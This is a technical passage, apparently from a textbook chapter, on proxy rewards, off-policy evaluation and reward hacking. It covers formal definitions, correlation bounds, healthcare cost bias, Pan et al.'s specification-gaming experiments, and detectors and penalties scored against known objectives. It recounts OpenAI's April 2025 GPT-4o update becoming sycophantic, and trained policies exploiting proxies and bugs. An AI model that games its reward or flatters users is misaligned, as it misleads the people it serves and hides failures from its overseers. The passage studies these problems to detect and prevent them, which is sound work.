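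Firms can also combine logs from several existing systems. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, consider an evaluator who can buy records from different logging policies at different prices. No single logging policy has to cover the target policy, as long as the mixture does. If 500 records come from a system that always sends reply B and 500 from one that always sends reply C, the average of all 1,000 rewards is an unbiased estimate of the average reward for a policy that sends each reply half the time.

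Their algorithm repeatedly finds the target policy with the least precise estimate, then buys a record from the logging policy expected to reduce that estimate's variance most per unit of cost. It outperformed standard ways of dividing the budget in simulations and in tests partly based on data from an AIDS drug trial. The method assumes that all the logging policies served the same population and that users responded in the same way. Records from successive versions of a product may violate this assumption because the users may have changed between versions.

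If the existing log is fixed, a small number of extra trials can fill its gaps. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call these trials probes, and choose them to minimise

Ψ(q) = Σ_{s,a} d_π(s, a)² / q(s, a)

where d_π is the target policy's occupancy and q is the occupancy of the log and probes combined, both scaled to sum to 1. Ψ equals 1 when the two match exactly and grows without limit as q approaches zero anywhere the target policy goes.

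The best probe policy often differs from the target policy. Suppose the help service has 1,000 records, 100 for B and none for C, and can run 100 probes to evaluate the half-B, half-C policy. Running that policy would bring the totals to about 150 B records and 50 C records. Using every probe on C instead gives 100 of each, which makes Ψ 25% lower. In tasks with many steps, the design must also account for the environment's dynamics, because a probe can reach a distant situation only through the situations that lead to it. The method therefore estimates the dynamics from the log and revises the plan after each batch of probes.

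Li and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid world, where the logging policy rarely reached the region that the target policy used most. The target policy's true value was 3.016. With 200 logged runs and no probes, occupancy weighting had a mean squared error of 8.0. Adding ten runs of the target policy reduced the error to 0.17, and adding ten designed probes instead reduced it to 0.05. Ten runs with random actions barely helped. With 200 probes, running the target policy did as well as the designed probes. In a simulated moon landing, increasing the log from 1,000 to 5,000 runs without probes did not reduce occupancy weighting's error, because the extra runs came from the same logging policy and missed the same situations.

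They also evaluated a driving policy against records of human drivers. With 1,000 logged scenarios, 50 designed probes reduced the typical error from 0.038 to 0.011, compared with 0.023 for 50 runs of the target policy. The probes ran in a simulator that replays recorded traffic, where a collision harms no one. On a road or in a hospital, an action may be missing from the log because people had good reason to avoid it, and testing it would mean taking the risk they avoided.

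## Recorded reward and intended objective

Randomised actions and well-chosen probes fill gaps in a log, and longer runs make a simulated average more precise. These steps improve the estimate of J(π, R) for whatever reward function R the evaluator supplies, but they do not show whether R matches the intended objective R*.

### Why the data do not determine the objective

Simulation and evaluation from logged data both take the reward function as an input, so if the reward is clicks, they estimate only the clicks a policy would get, even when the estimate is perfect.

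A better calculation from the same logs would not help. Suppose two companies run the help service and both choose among the three replies at random, so that their logs cover every policy. At both companies, users click 50% of the time after reply A, 60% after B and 95% after C. At the first company, C solves 10% of problems. At the second, the fault does clear within a day, and C solves 95%. Neither company records whether problems were solved, so the two logs follow the same probability distribution, and any estimate computed from them has the same expected value. Yet the deployed objective of always-C is 0.10 at the first company and 0.95 at the second. Statisticians say that a quantity is not identified when it can differ between two situations that produce the same distribution of data.

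Randomising treatment would have distinguished the two hospitals with identical logs in the earlier example. The two help services already randomise every reply, so their logs have full coverage and no hidden causes, but the question remains open.

Intended objectives can also differ when the facts are the same. One operator may want the service to solve as many problems as possible, while another may want users to learn to solve problems themselves, even if fewer get an immediate solution. A complete record of every session would not show which objective an operator intends.

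A simulator can include a variable called "solved", but its builders have to decide how often each reply solves a problem. If they fit their simulated users to the click log, they can learn how often users click after C and will have to guess how many remain stuck. The simulator will then return a precise value for R*, though the value depends on that guess.

Assumptions about how the recorded reward relates to the objective can narrow the range. If every user whose problem is solved clicks the button, the share of solved problems can be no higher than the click rate. That share is then between 0 and 0.60 for always-B and between 0 and 0.95 for always-C, so an operator still could not tell which policy is better.

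### Complaints, repeat visits and follow-up calls

Real logs usually contain more than one outcome. A shop records which customers returned their purchases, and a help service may record which users complained or wrote again. An evaluator can include any of these outcomes in the reward function, but even a log with many outcomes may not contain the intended objective.

Such records help to the extent that they measure the objective. Suppose the help service stores whether a user writes again about the same fault within three days. Most users who receive C would write again, and an operator could see from the repeat contacts that C works badly. But repeat contact is also a proxy, because users who give up or move to a competitor do not write again. A policy trained to minimise repeat contacts could therefore do so by discouraging users from asking for more help.

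Measuring the objective directly on a random sample avoids this problem. Suppose the log holds 10,000 sessions with reply B, and the operator telephones 200 of these users, chosen at random, to ask whether the reply solved their problem. The calls alone would estimate the share of solved problems with a standard error of about 0.035. The operator can get a more precise estimate by using the calls to correct the click rate. If everyone whose problem was solved clicked, the click rate is too high by the share of users who clicked although their problem was not solved. That share is 0.05 for B, and 200 calls estimate it with a standard error of about 0.015. Subtracting the estimated share from the click rate in the full log gives an expected estimate of 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.016. Reaching that precision with calls alone would take more than four times as many calls.

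The calls must also cover the actions the new policy will take. The correction is 0 for reply A, 0.05 for B and 0.85 for C, so an operator who called only users given A or B would badly underestimate the correction for always-C. The method also assumes that users who answer the telephone resemble those who don't, and that users know whether the fault has gone. For some objectives, nobody can supply the answer, even for a sample of users. A user who asks for career advice, for example, may not know for years whether it was good.

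### Predicting an outcome that arrives later

When the objective is a long-term outcome, researchers often predict it from short-term ones, called surrogates. A subscription service might want to know how a discount affects revenue over three years but have only a few months of results. In one widely used method, the surrogate index of Athey and colleagues, the evaluator uses historical data containing both kinds of outcome to fit a model μ(S, X), the average long-term outcome for people with surrogates S and initial characteristics X. The evaluator then applies it to a new experiment in which only the surrogates are available so far.

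*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the method. The experiment itself must be free of confounding. Two further conditions link the short-term and long-term outcomes:

- Surrogacy: within the experiment, once S and X are known, the treatment gives no further information about the long-term outcome Y.
- Comparability: for people with the same S and X, Y has the same distribution in the historical data as in the experiment.

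Under these conditions, the average long-term outcome of treatment a is

E[Y(a)] = E[ E[ μ(S, X) | treatment a, X ] ]

The inner average is over the surrogates of people who received treatment a, and the outer average is over the characteristics of everyone in the experiment. Surrogacy holds if the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) studies price discounts, so surrogacy there requires that a discount affect long-term retention and revenue only through intermediate outcomes the researchers observe, such as how much content customers consume and how much they spend early on.

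The surrogate index can be badly wrong, as reply C shows. Suppose the help service surveyed all its users last year, when it sent only A and B, and found that it had solved 50.5% of problems and that 51% of users had clicked. If everyone whose problem was solved clicked, then 99% of users who clicked had their problem solved. The service now tries C in an experiment, and 95% of users click. The surrogate index predicts that C solves 0.95 × 0.99 = 94% of problems, but it solves 10%. Surrogacy fails because the share of clicking users whose problem was solved depends heavily on the reply, and after C it is only about 11%. For B, the index predicts 59% and the true figure is 55%, an error that an operator might never notice.

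Adding repeat contact as a second surrogate would improve the prediction of the long-term outcome, since a user who clicks and then writes again probably still has the problem. Whether a set of surrogates is sufficient depends on which policies the evaluator compares. Sufficiency is harder to establish for a policy trained to raise the surrogates, because training rewards any way of raising them, including ways that don't improve the long-term outcome.

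*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both conditions as forms of invariance. Surrogacy requires the relation between short-term and long-term outcomes to be the same in the treatment and control groups, and comparability requires it to be the same in past experiments and the new one. The paper relaxes both conditions by using aggregate results from many past experiments instead of individual records, because the relation between average outcomes can be stable even when the variation among individuals differs between groups or experiments. But a regression of long-term on short-term results across experiments needs at least as many experiments as there are short-term periods, and typically many more. With daily results for two weeks, that means at least 14 experiments old enough to have long-term results. The approach still assumes that the new policy will follow the pattern of the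 old ones.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

If an evaluator has to rely on a proxy, it would be useful to know when optimising it is safe. Skalse and colleagues give a strict answer. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J(π, R₁) < J(π′, R₁) and J(π, R₂) > J(π′, R₂)

Two reward functions are hackable for a set of policies if moving from some policy π in the set to another policy π′ raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. Clicks and solved problems are unhackable for the set {always-A, always-B} because B does better on both, but adding always-C makes them hackable.

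The definition is hard to satisfy. Skalse and colleagues consider a robot that chooses which rooms to clean, where the owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one, although it treats some unequal choices as equal. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy becomes hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

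Those examples allow only a fixed list of choices. Once policies may be random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Suppose, in another variation on the help service, that A, B and C solve 50%, 90% and 95% of problems, with click rates of 50%, 60% and 95% as before. Both reward functions rank C above B and B above A. But a policy that sends A and C equally often scores 0.725 on both, which is higher than always sending B on clicks (0.60) but lower on solved problems (0.90).

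The general result follows because a policy's value is the sum of occupancy times reward, so each reward function has one direction of change in occupancy that raises value fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in occupancy raises one value and lowers the other, and policies that randomize their actions can make small changes in every direction. The result also holds if the set contains only policies close to the best proxy score, so excluding low-scoring policies does not prevent hacking. For any finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, some unhackable proxy other than a perfect substitute exists, although a learning algorithm is not limited to a short list.

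Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a disagreement even if training would never find the policies involved. It also treats both directions of disagreement alike, although a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value is usually harmless. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They recommend using learned reward functions to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. That validation again requires some measure of the objective.

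In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which represents the ordinary behaviour designers usually have in mind when they choose a proxy to track the objective. In traffic, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do. A reward function is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situation-action pairs that the base policy visits, weighted by occupancy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the base policy.

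This definition excludes reward functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Training a policy on that would lower its true value, but few people would call it reward hacking. The definition also excludes mediocre policies that do no worse than the base policy. It allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in states the base policy rarely or never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues note that reward functions learned from human judgements fit the same pattern, because people judge outputs from one policy, and the learned function can be accurate on those outputs but inaccurate elsewhere.

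For an evaluator with a log, the natural base policy is the logging policy. The help service's log contains only two replies, and B is better on both measures, so the correlation between clicks and solved problems is exactly 1. The policy that maximises clicks is always-C, which solves 10% of problems compared with 50.5% under the logging policy, so it is a reward hack by this definition. Telephoning every user in the log would not have revealed this, because none of them received C.

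Whether a policy counts as harmful also depends on the threshold. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls a policy's performance detrimental if it is worse than deploying no system at all. If users could solve none of their problems without the help service, always-C would be better than no service, and so not detrimental, although it is much worse than the policy it replaced. To separate small harms from catastrophes, the paper adds a second, usually far lower reference point, which is the value of a course of events that has no connection with what people want.

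### What a correlation in the log guarantees

A positive correlation between the proxy and the intended objective under the base policy limits how much harm a new policy can do, provided the new policy stays close enough to the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) prove this bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The correlation does not guarantee that a policy with a higher proxy score is better.

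First rescale both reward functions so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call the rescaled proxy P and the rescaled objective T. Let L be the new policy's occupancy of a pair of situation and action divided by the base policy's, with both occupancies scaled to sum to 1. All averages below are over the base policy. L has mean 1, and its variance is the chi-squared divergence χ², a measure of how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's:

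χ² = Σ_{s,a} d_π(s, a)² / d_base(s, a) − 1

The new policy's gain on the proxy is g = E[(L − 1)P], and its gain on the objective is E[(L − 1)T]. Because the correlation is r, the objective splits into a part that follows the proxy and an unrelated part U with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

T = rP + √(1 − r²) U

The change in behaviour splits in the same way, into gP and a remainder W that has no correlation with P. The variance of W is χ² − g². Multiplying the two expressions and averaging gives

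true gain = r·g + √(1 − r²) E[WU]

The average product of two quantities with mean zero is never lower than minus the product of their standard deviations. Therefore

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

The first term is the improvement that carries over from the proxy to the objective. The second is the most damage the rest of the change in behaviour could do. No tighter bound is possible without further information, because whenever χ² exceeds g², some objective with correlation r makes the damage exactly that large.

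Suppose r = 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation, so g = 1. The table shows the guaranteed gain for policies at different distances from the base policy.

| χ² | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 1,000 logged records | Guaranteed gain in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 500 | 0.80 |
| 1.25 | 2.25 | 444 | 0.50 |
| 2.78 | 3.78 | 265 | 0 |
| 5.00 | 6.00 | 167 | −0.40 |

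The guarantee is 0.8 − 0.6 × √0.25 = 0.5 for χ² = 1.25 and 0.8 − 0.6 × √4 = −0.4 for χ² = 5. A negative figure means only that the correlation does not rule out the policy being worse than the base policy. The guarantee reaches zero at χ² = g²/(1 − r²). The earlier bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is somewhat looser, giving 0.41 and −0.43 in the same two cases.

The second column relates this bound to importance weighting. L is the occupancy ratio, which in a one-step problem is the usual importance weight. Its mean square is 1 + χ², so χ² determines both how imprecise an estimate from the log is and how far a good proxy score can be trusted. More data reduces only the imprecision. At χ² = 5, increasing the log from 1,000 records to 100,000 raises the effective sample size from 167 to about 16,700 and cuts the standard error of the proxy gain by a factor of ten, but the guaranteed gain in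 the objective stays at −0.40.

The bound also requires coverage. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation does not constrain the true reward for situation-action pairs that the base policy never visits, so that reward could be arbitrarily low. For always-B, with r = 1, the bound guarantees a gain of 3 standard deviations, equal to the actual increase from 0.505 to 0.55. For always-C it gives no guarantee, even though the correlation in the log is also 1.

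If the service instead sent C in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, B in 100 and A in the other 899, the correlation between clicks and solved problems would fall from 1 to 0.42. For always-C, χ² would be 999, and the bound would allow the objective to fall by up to 20.5 standard deviations, from about 0.505 to 0.10. Switching to always-C would cause exactly this fall. If the service sent C in 2% of sessions and A in 88%, the correlation would be −0.76, and clicks would no longer count as a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

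To calculate these correlations, the operator would have to find out whether the sessions with C solved anything. Because r depends on the intended objective, it can't be calculated from a log that records only the proxy. An audit can estimate r, but rare actions can change it greatly. A random audit of 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance of including no C, and the operator would then have no reason to doubt a correlation of 1. Liu and colleagues write that it may only be possible to estimate r approximately, and that there is no principled method for choosing its best value. Both research groups use their bounds to design training methods that penalise departures from the base policy, and they test these methods in simulated environments where the objective is known.

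### Health costs and health needs

A proxy can correlate highly with the objective overall while failing consistently for one group of people. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this in software that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for programmes offering dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. At the hospital in the study, it automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile, and it referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

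The researchers had the predictions, insurance claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software worked well for both groups when judged by costs. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An evaluator who used cost as the outcome would have found little wrong, no matter how many records were available.

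At the same score, however, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the difference to the choice of cost as the outcome. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate predictions of cost understated how ill they were. The researchers suggest barriers to obtaining care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system as possible reasons for the lower costs.

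A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The models looked similar by ordinary measures of accuracy. The 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model. Doctors, who made most of the enrolment decisions, corrected only a small part of the difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the risk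 score alone.

This case suggests that better records can help, because the hospital already held data on patients' health that the researchers could compare with costs. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify which of three candidate outcomes was least distorted. But somebody has to propose the candidates and decide what counts as distortion. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it depends partly on whether a doctor has diagnosed them. The programme is also meant to help patients who will benefit, and they may not be the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues say that health systems assume the two groups are the same.

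Improving predictions of a proxy can make predictions of the objective worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the example of predicting arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed fewer offences. That person is more likely to be arrested again but, if neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, less likely to offend again. A model that includes neighbourhood therefore predicts arrests better but crime worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if the feature's correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs when the other features are held fixed. Checking the signs requires data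 on the true outcome, which researchers rarely have.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the hospital case, the evaluators had only past records. OpenAI had favourable results both offline and with live users when it released a flawed update to its language model GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, encouraging their anger or urging them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

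OpenAI trains such updates with a combination of reward signals, and for this one it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable replies.

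Before the release, the model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions. The small number of users in OpenAI's A/B test also seemed to like the new version. The company's A/B tests use ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Ratings were therefore part of both the training signal and the live evaluation, so a model that had learned to earn approval through flattery could do well on both. None of the evaluations that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy.

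An A/B test observes real users responding to the new model, so it largely avoids the problems of inaccurate simulators and missing actions. At best, off-policy evaluation reproduces the result of such a test, so estimating the same ratings from old conversations would have repeated the mistake, even with perfect weights. The small test may also have missed effects that appear only when people use a model for longer. OpenAI's account does not give figures for the results, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from the choice of measures and how much from the short trial.

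Some of the company's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers talk to each new model and judge whether its behaviour matches the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of intended behaviour, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The testers had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and their impressions were imprecise, but those impressions came closer to measuring the intended objective than the ratings did. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and will block a release over qualitative concerns even when A/B results look good.

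## Studying reward hacking where the objective is known

OpenAI had no test of sycophancy to compare with its users' ratings. In a known environment, researchers can train a policy on a proxy and then compute the policy's value under both the proxy and the intended objective, as often as they like.

### Reply C in a known environment

Suppose researchers build a simulated help service that follows the original table exactly, so the program also records whether each reply solved the simulated user's problem. They can run always-C for a million sessions and find that it earns 0.95 on clicks and 0.10 on solved problems. To learn this, the operator of the real service would have to send C to real users, call them afterwards, and leave nine in ten with their problem unsolved.

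The researchers can also change how hard a system optimises while keeping everything else fixed. Suppose the simulated service sends A in 899 sessions out of 1,000, B in 100 and C in one. A new system draws n candidate replies at random from this mix and sends the one with the highest click rate, so it optimises harder as n increases. It sends A only if all n candidates are A, which has probability 0.899^n, and it sends C if at least one candidate is C, which has probability 1 − 0.999^n.

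| Candidates drawn (n) | Share of sessions with C | Click rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.569 | 0.528 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.595 | 0.535 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.633 | 0.507 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.821 | 0.265 |

The click rate rises with every row of the table. The share of solved problems also rises at first, because the search replaces A with B, but it peaks at about 24 candidates and then falls as the search selects C more often. A developer who stopped testing at n = 20 would conclude that clicks are a good guide to solved problems. In a real service, the users and their problems would also change between versions, and the operator would see only the click rate.

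Researchers can also use the last column to check whether safeguards give the correct answers. A warning system for this service should pass the version with n = 10 and flag the one with n = 1,000, and researchers can count how often it does.

Researchers can also write a bad policy on purpose. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid in which a robot can either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy counts the cells that a cheap sensor does not read as dirty, and the true reward counts the pieces of dirt delivered to the bin. Osei wrote one policy that covers any dirt it reaches and another that always delivers it. Over 20 random layouts, the two policies scored 24.0 and 23.9 on the proxy, but 0 and 3.6 out of a possible 4 on the true reward. This check required no training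 and showed that the proxy does not distinguish covering dirt from delivering it. A neural network that Osei trained on the proxy in a single layout also delivered nothing.

### Nine proxies under increasing pressure

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a wider set of experiments in four environments. In a traffic simulator, the policy controls the acceleration of a few cars among others that follow a standard model of human driving. In a pandemic simulator based on data from Austin, Texas, the policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions each day, and it observes test results but not the true number of infections. In a medical simulator, the policy gives insulin every five minutes to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

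For these environments, they wrote nine proxies, each flawed in one of three ways. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. A proxy with an "ontological" misspecification uses a different measure of the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area. They trained policies on each proxy, mainly varying the size of the neural network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and scored the policies on the true reward.

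| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Does the true reward fall in larger networks? | Is the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises health costs too little | No | – |
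| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | No | – |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | No | – |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size, and the policy's behaviour usually became qualitatively different at the same size. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions.

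The clearest example occurs where cars from a ramp merge onto a highway and the proxy is average speed. With smaller networks, the controlled cars merge and slow the others slightly. With larger networks, the controlled cars stop on the ramp and never merge. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and a merge would slow every car from 20 to 18 metres per second. If the car merges, the average speed is 18. If it stops, the other 19 cars stay at 20, and the average is 19 × 20/20 = 19. But the passengers in the stationary car never arrive, so the average commute time gets much worse. Nothing in the smaller networks' proxy or true rewards would have led a researcher to expect this.

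Network size is only one source of pressure on a proxy. In Riverraid, the proxy that penalised jerky movement too little caused no trouble in larger networks, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. In traffic, giving the policy finer control over acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward. A single test with a larger model therefore cannot rule out that a proxy will fail under another kind of pressure.

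The other Riverraid proxy, which rewarded survival and penalised shooting, worked better than its design might suggest. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so the game score rose along with the proxy. But some of the trained policies exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of a level while the simulation continues. The stationary plane survives without needing to shoot, so it earns a high proxy reward. Researchers who know the true objective can detect exploits they didn't anticipate, such as this one, because they can measure the true reward for whatever the policy does.

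Whether a behaviour counts as hacking in these worlds depends on the objective the researchers chose. In the glucose experiment, Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and a hospital visit for dangerously low blood sugar at $1,350. Larger networks reduced the risk of such an episode but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but made health the true reward and let the cost of insulin shape the proxy. Spending more on insulin to lower a patient's risk could be a failure in the first study and a success in the second. The objective is known in the sense that researchers stipulated it, which is enough for studying how optimising a proxy can lead away from it.

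### Correlation before and after training

Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were just poor measures of the true reward. For each network size, they took one policy from the first 1% of training and one from when the proxy score was highest, ran each 30 times, and correlated the proxy and true rewards across the runs. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, even for some proxies that led to hacking. It was lower for the trained policies than for the early ones, but still high.

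The highway merge was the exception, with a negative correlation. The appendix also reports that the most highly correlated pairs of rewards led to no hacking, and the negatively correlated pairs led to the most. Correlation therefore helped predict hacking in these experiments, but a positive correlation did not rule it out.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied the same substitution of speed for commute time and found a clear positive correlation. They measured it at each step while the controlled cars drove as people do, whereas Pan and colleagues compared whole runs of policies in training. The correlation no longer held once training had made stopping on the ramp common.

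### Scoring detectors

Pan and colleagues also asked whether a program could spot a bad policy without access to the true reward. The program gets a trusted policy, from a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results, and a new policy to classify as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers had labelled the new policies by their true reward, leaving out ambiguous ones. The proposed detectors measure how differently the two policies choose actions in the same situations and flag the new policy if the difference is large.

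Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector that averaged one measure of distance over each run scored 88.9% on a task where cars pass through a highway bottleneck. The same detector scored 52.7% on the merging task when the proxy used average speed instead of commute time, and 45.2% in the pandemic simulator. Another detector, which used the range of the distances instead of their average, scored 88.1% in the pandemic simulator but 57.1% on the merging task when the proxy measured speed near the merge. All three reported detectors fell below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

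The samples were small. The pandemic task had six problematic and seven acceptable policies, or 42 pairs, so the two scores there correspond to 19 and 37 correctly ordered pairs. Still, the contrast suggests that an operator choosing between the two detectors would need the true reward to tell which one works for a given task.

Distance from a trusted policy is an ambiguous signal because better policies also differ from it. In the help service, always-B changes the reply in 90% of sessions and solves more problems. A policy that replaces A with C in 5% of sessions differs much less from the current one, but it lowers the share of solved problems from 0.505 to 0.485. A detector based on distance would flag always-B instead of this worse policy.

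Detectors that rely on the known objective can look more useful than they are. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tests six detectors on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. Together, the detectors found 81.7% of the episodes that the experts had labelled as hacking, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged had that label. But two of the six compare the proxy with the true reward. Those two can monitor training in a simulator, but they can't be used on a log that holds only clicks, because it doesn't include the true reward.

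### Scoring remedies

Laidlaw and colleagues penalized policies for departing from a base policy and tested this penalty in five environments where the objective is known. They reused the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and added two more. In one, a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered. In the other, a language model writes replies and reward models score them.

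The table covers two kinds of penalty. An action penalty compares how often the new policy and the base policy choose each action in the same situation. An occupancy penalty compares how often the two policies reach each situation, or each pair of situation and action. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best version and strength of each kind of penalty. Higher is better throughout, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

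| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, action penalty | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as above |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not trained |

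In every environment, training on the proxy without a penalty gave a far worse result than the base policy, while training with an occupancy penalty improved on the base policy. The two penalties are equivalent for the language model because each prompt is a one-step problem.

In the glucose simulator, suppose a policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. The action penalty stays small, while the occupancy penalty rises because blood sugar seldom reaches such levels under the base policy.

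Because the true reward is known, the penalised policies can be compared with policies trained on it directly, shown in the last row. Training on the true reward raised the traffic score by 1.35 over the base policy, and the occupancy penalty achieved 1.13 of that, or 84%. The share was 86% for glucose but only 21% for the pandemic simulator, where the penalised policy avoided disaster but left most of the possible improvement unrealised. The comparison is imperfect, since in the tomato world the penalised policy did better than the one trained on the true reward.

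The figures in the two penalty rows also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, nobody can do when the true reward is unknown. The table therefore shows that a good strength exists, but an operator with only the proxy would need another way to find it. This problem is smaller for occupancy penalties, which Laidlaw and colleagues found worked well over a wider range of strengths than action penalties, so a rough guess is more likely to be good enough.

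Liu and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on the true reward. Their method looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy. They chose the assumed correlation by the resulting worst-case value, which they can compute without the true reward, and settled on correlations from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. In the same five environments, their policies had better worst-case values than policies from Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward.

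Liu and colleagues also found that, in practice, the earlier method gave too few training updates to the neural network that estimates the occupancy ratio between the two policies. As a result, the penalised policies sometimes still reached situations that the base policy never visited. Training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced this. When calculating worst-case values, they left out runs that reached such situations and reported separately how common those runs were. Their worst-case figures therefore exclude the original problem with reply C, which the logging policy never sent.

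### Repairing the proxy

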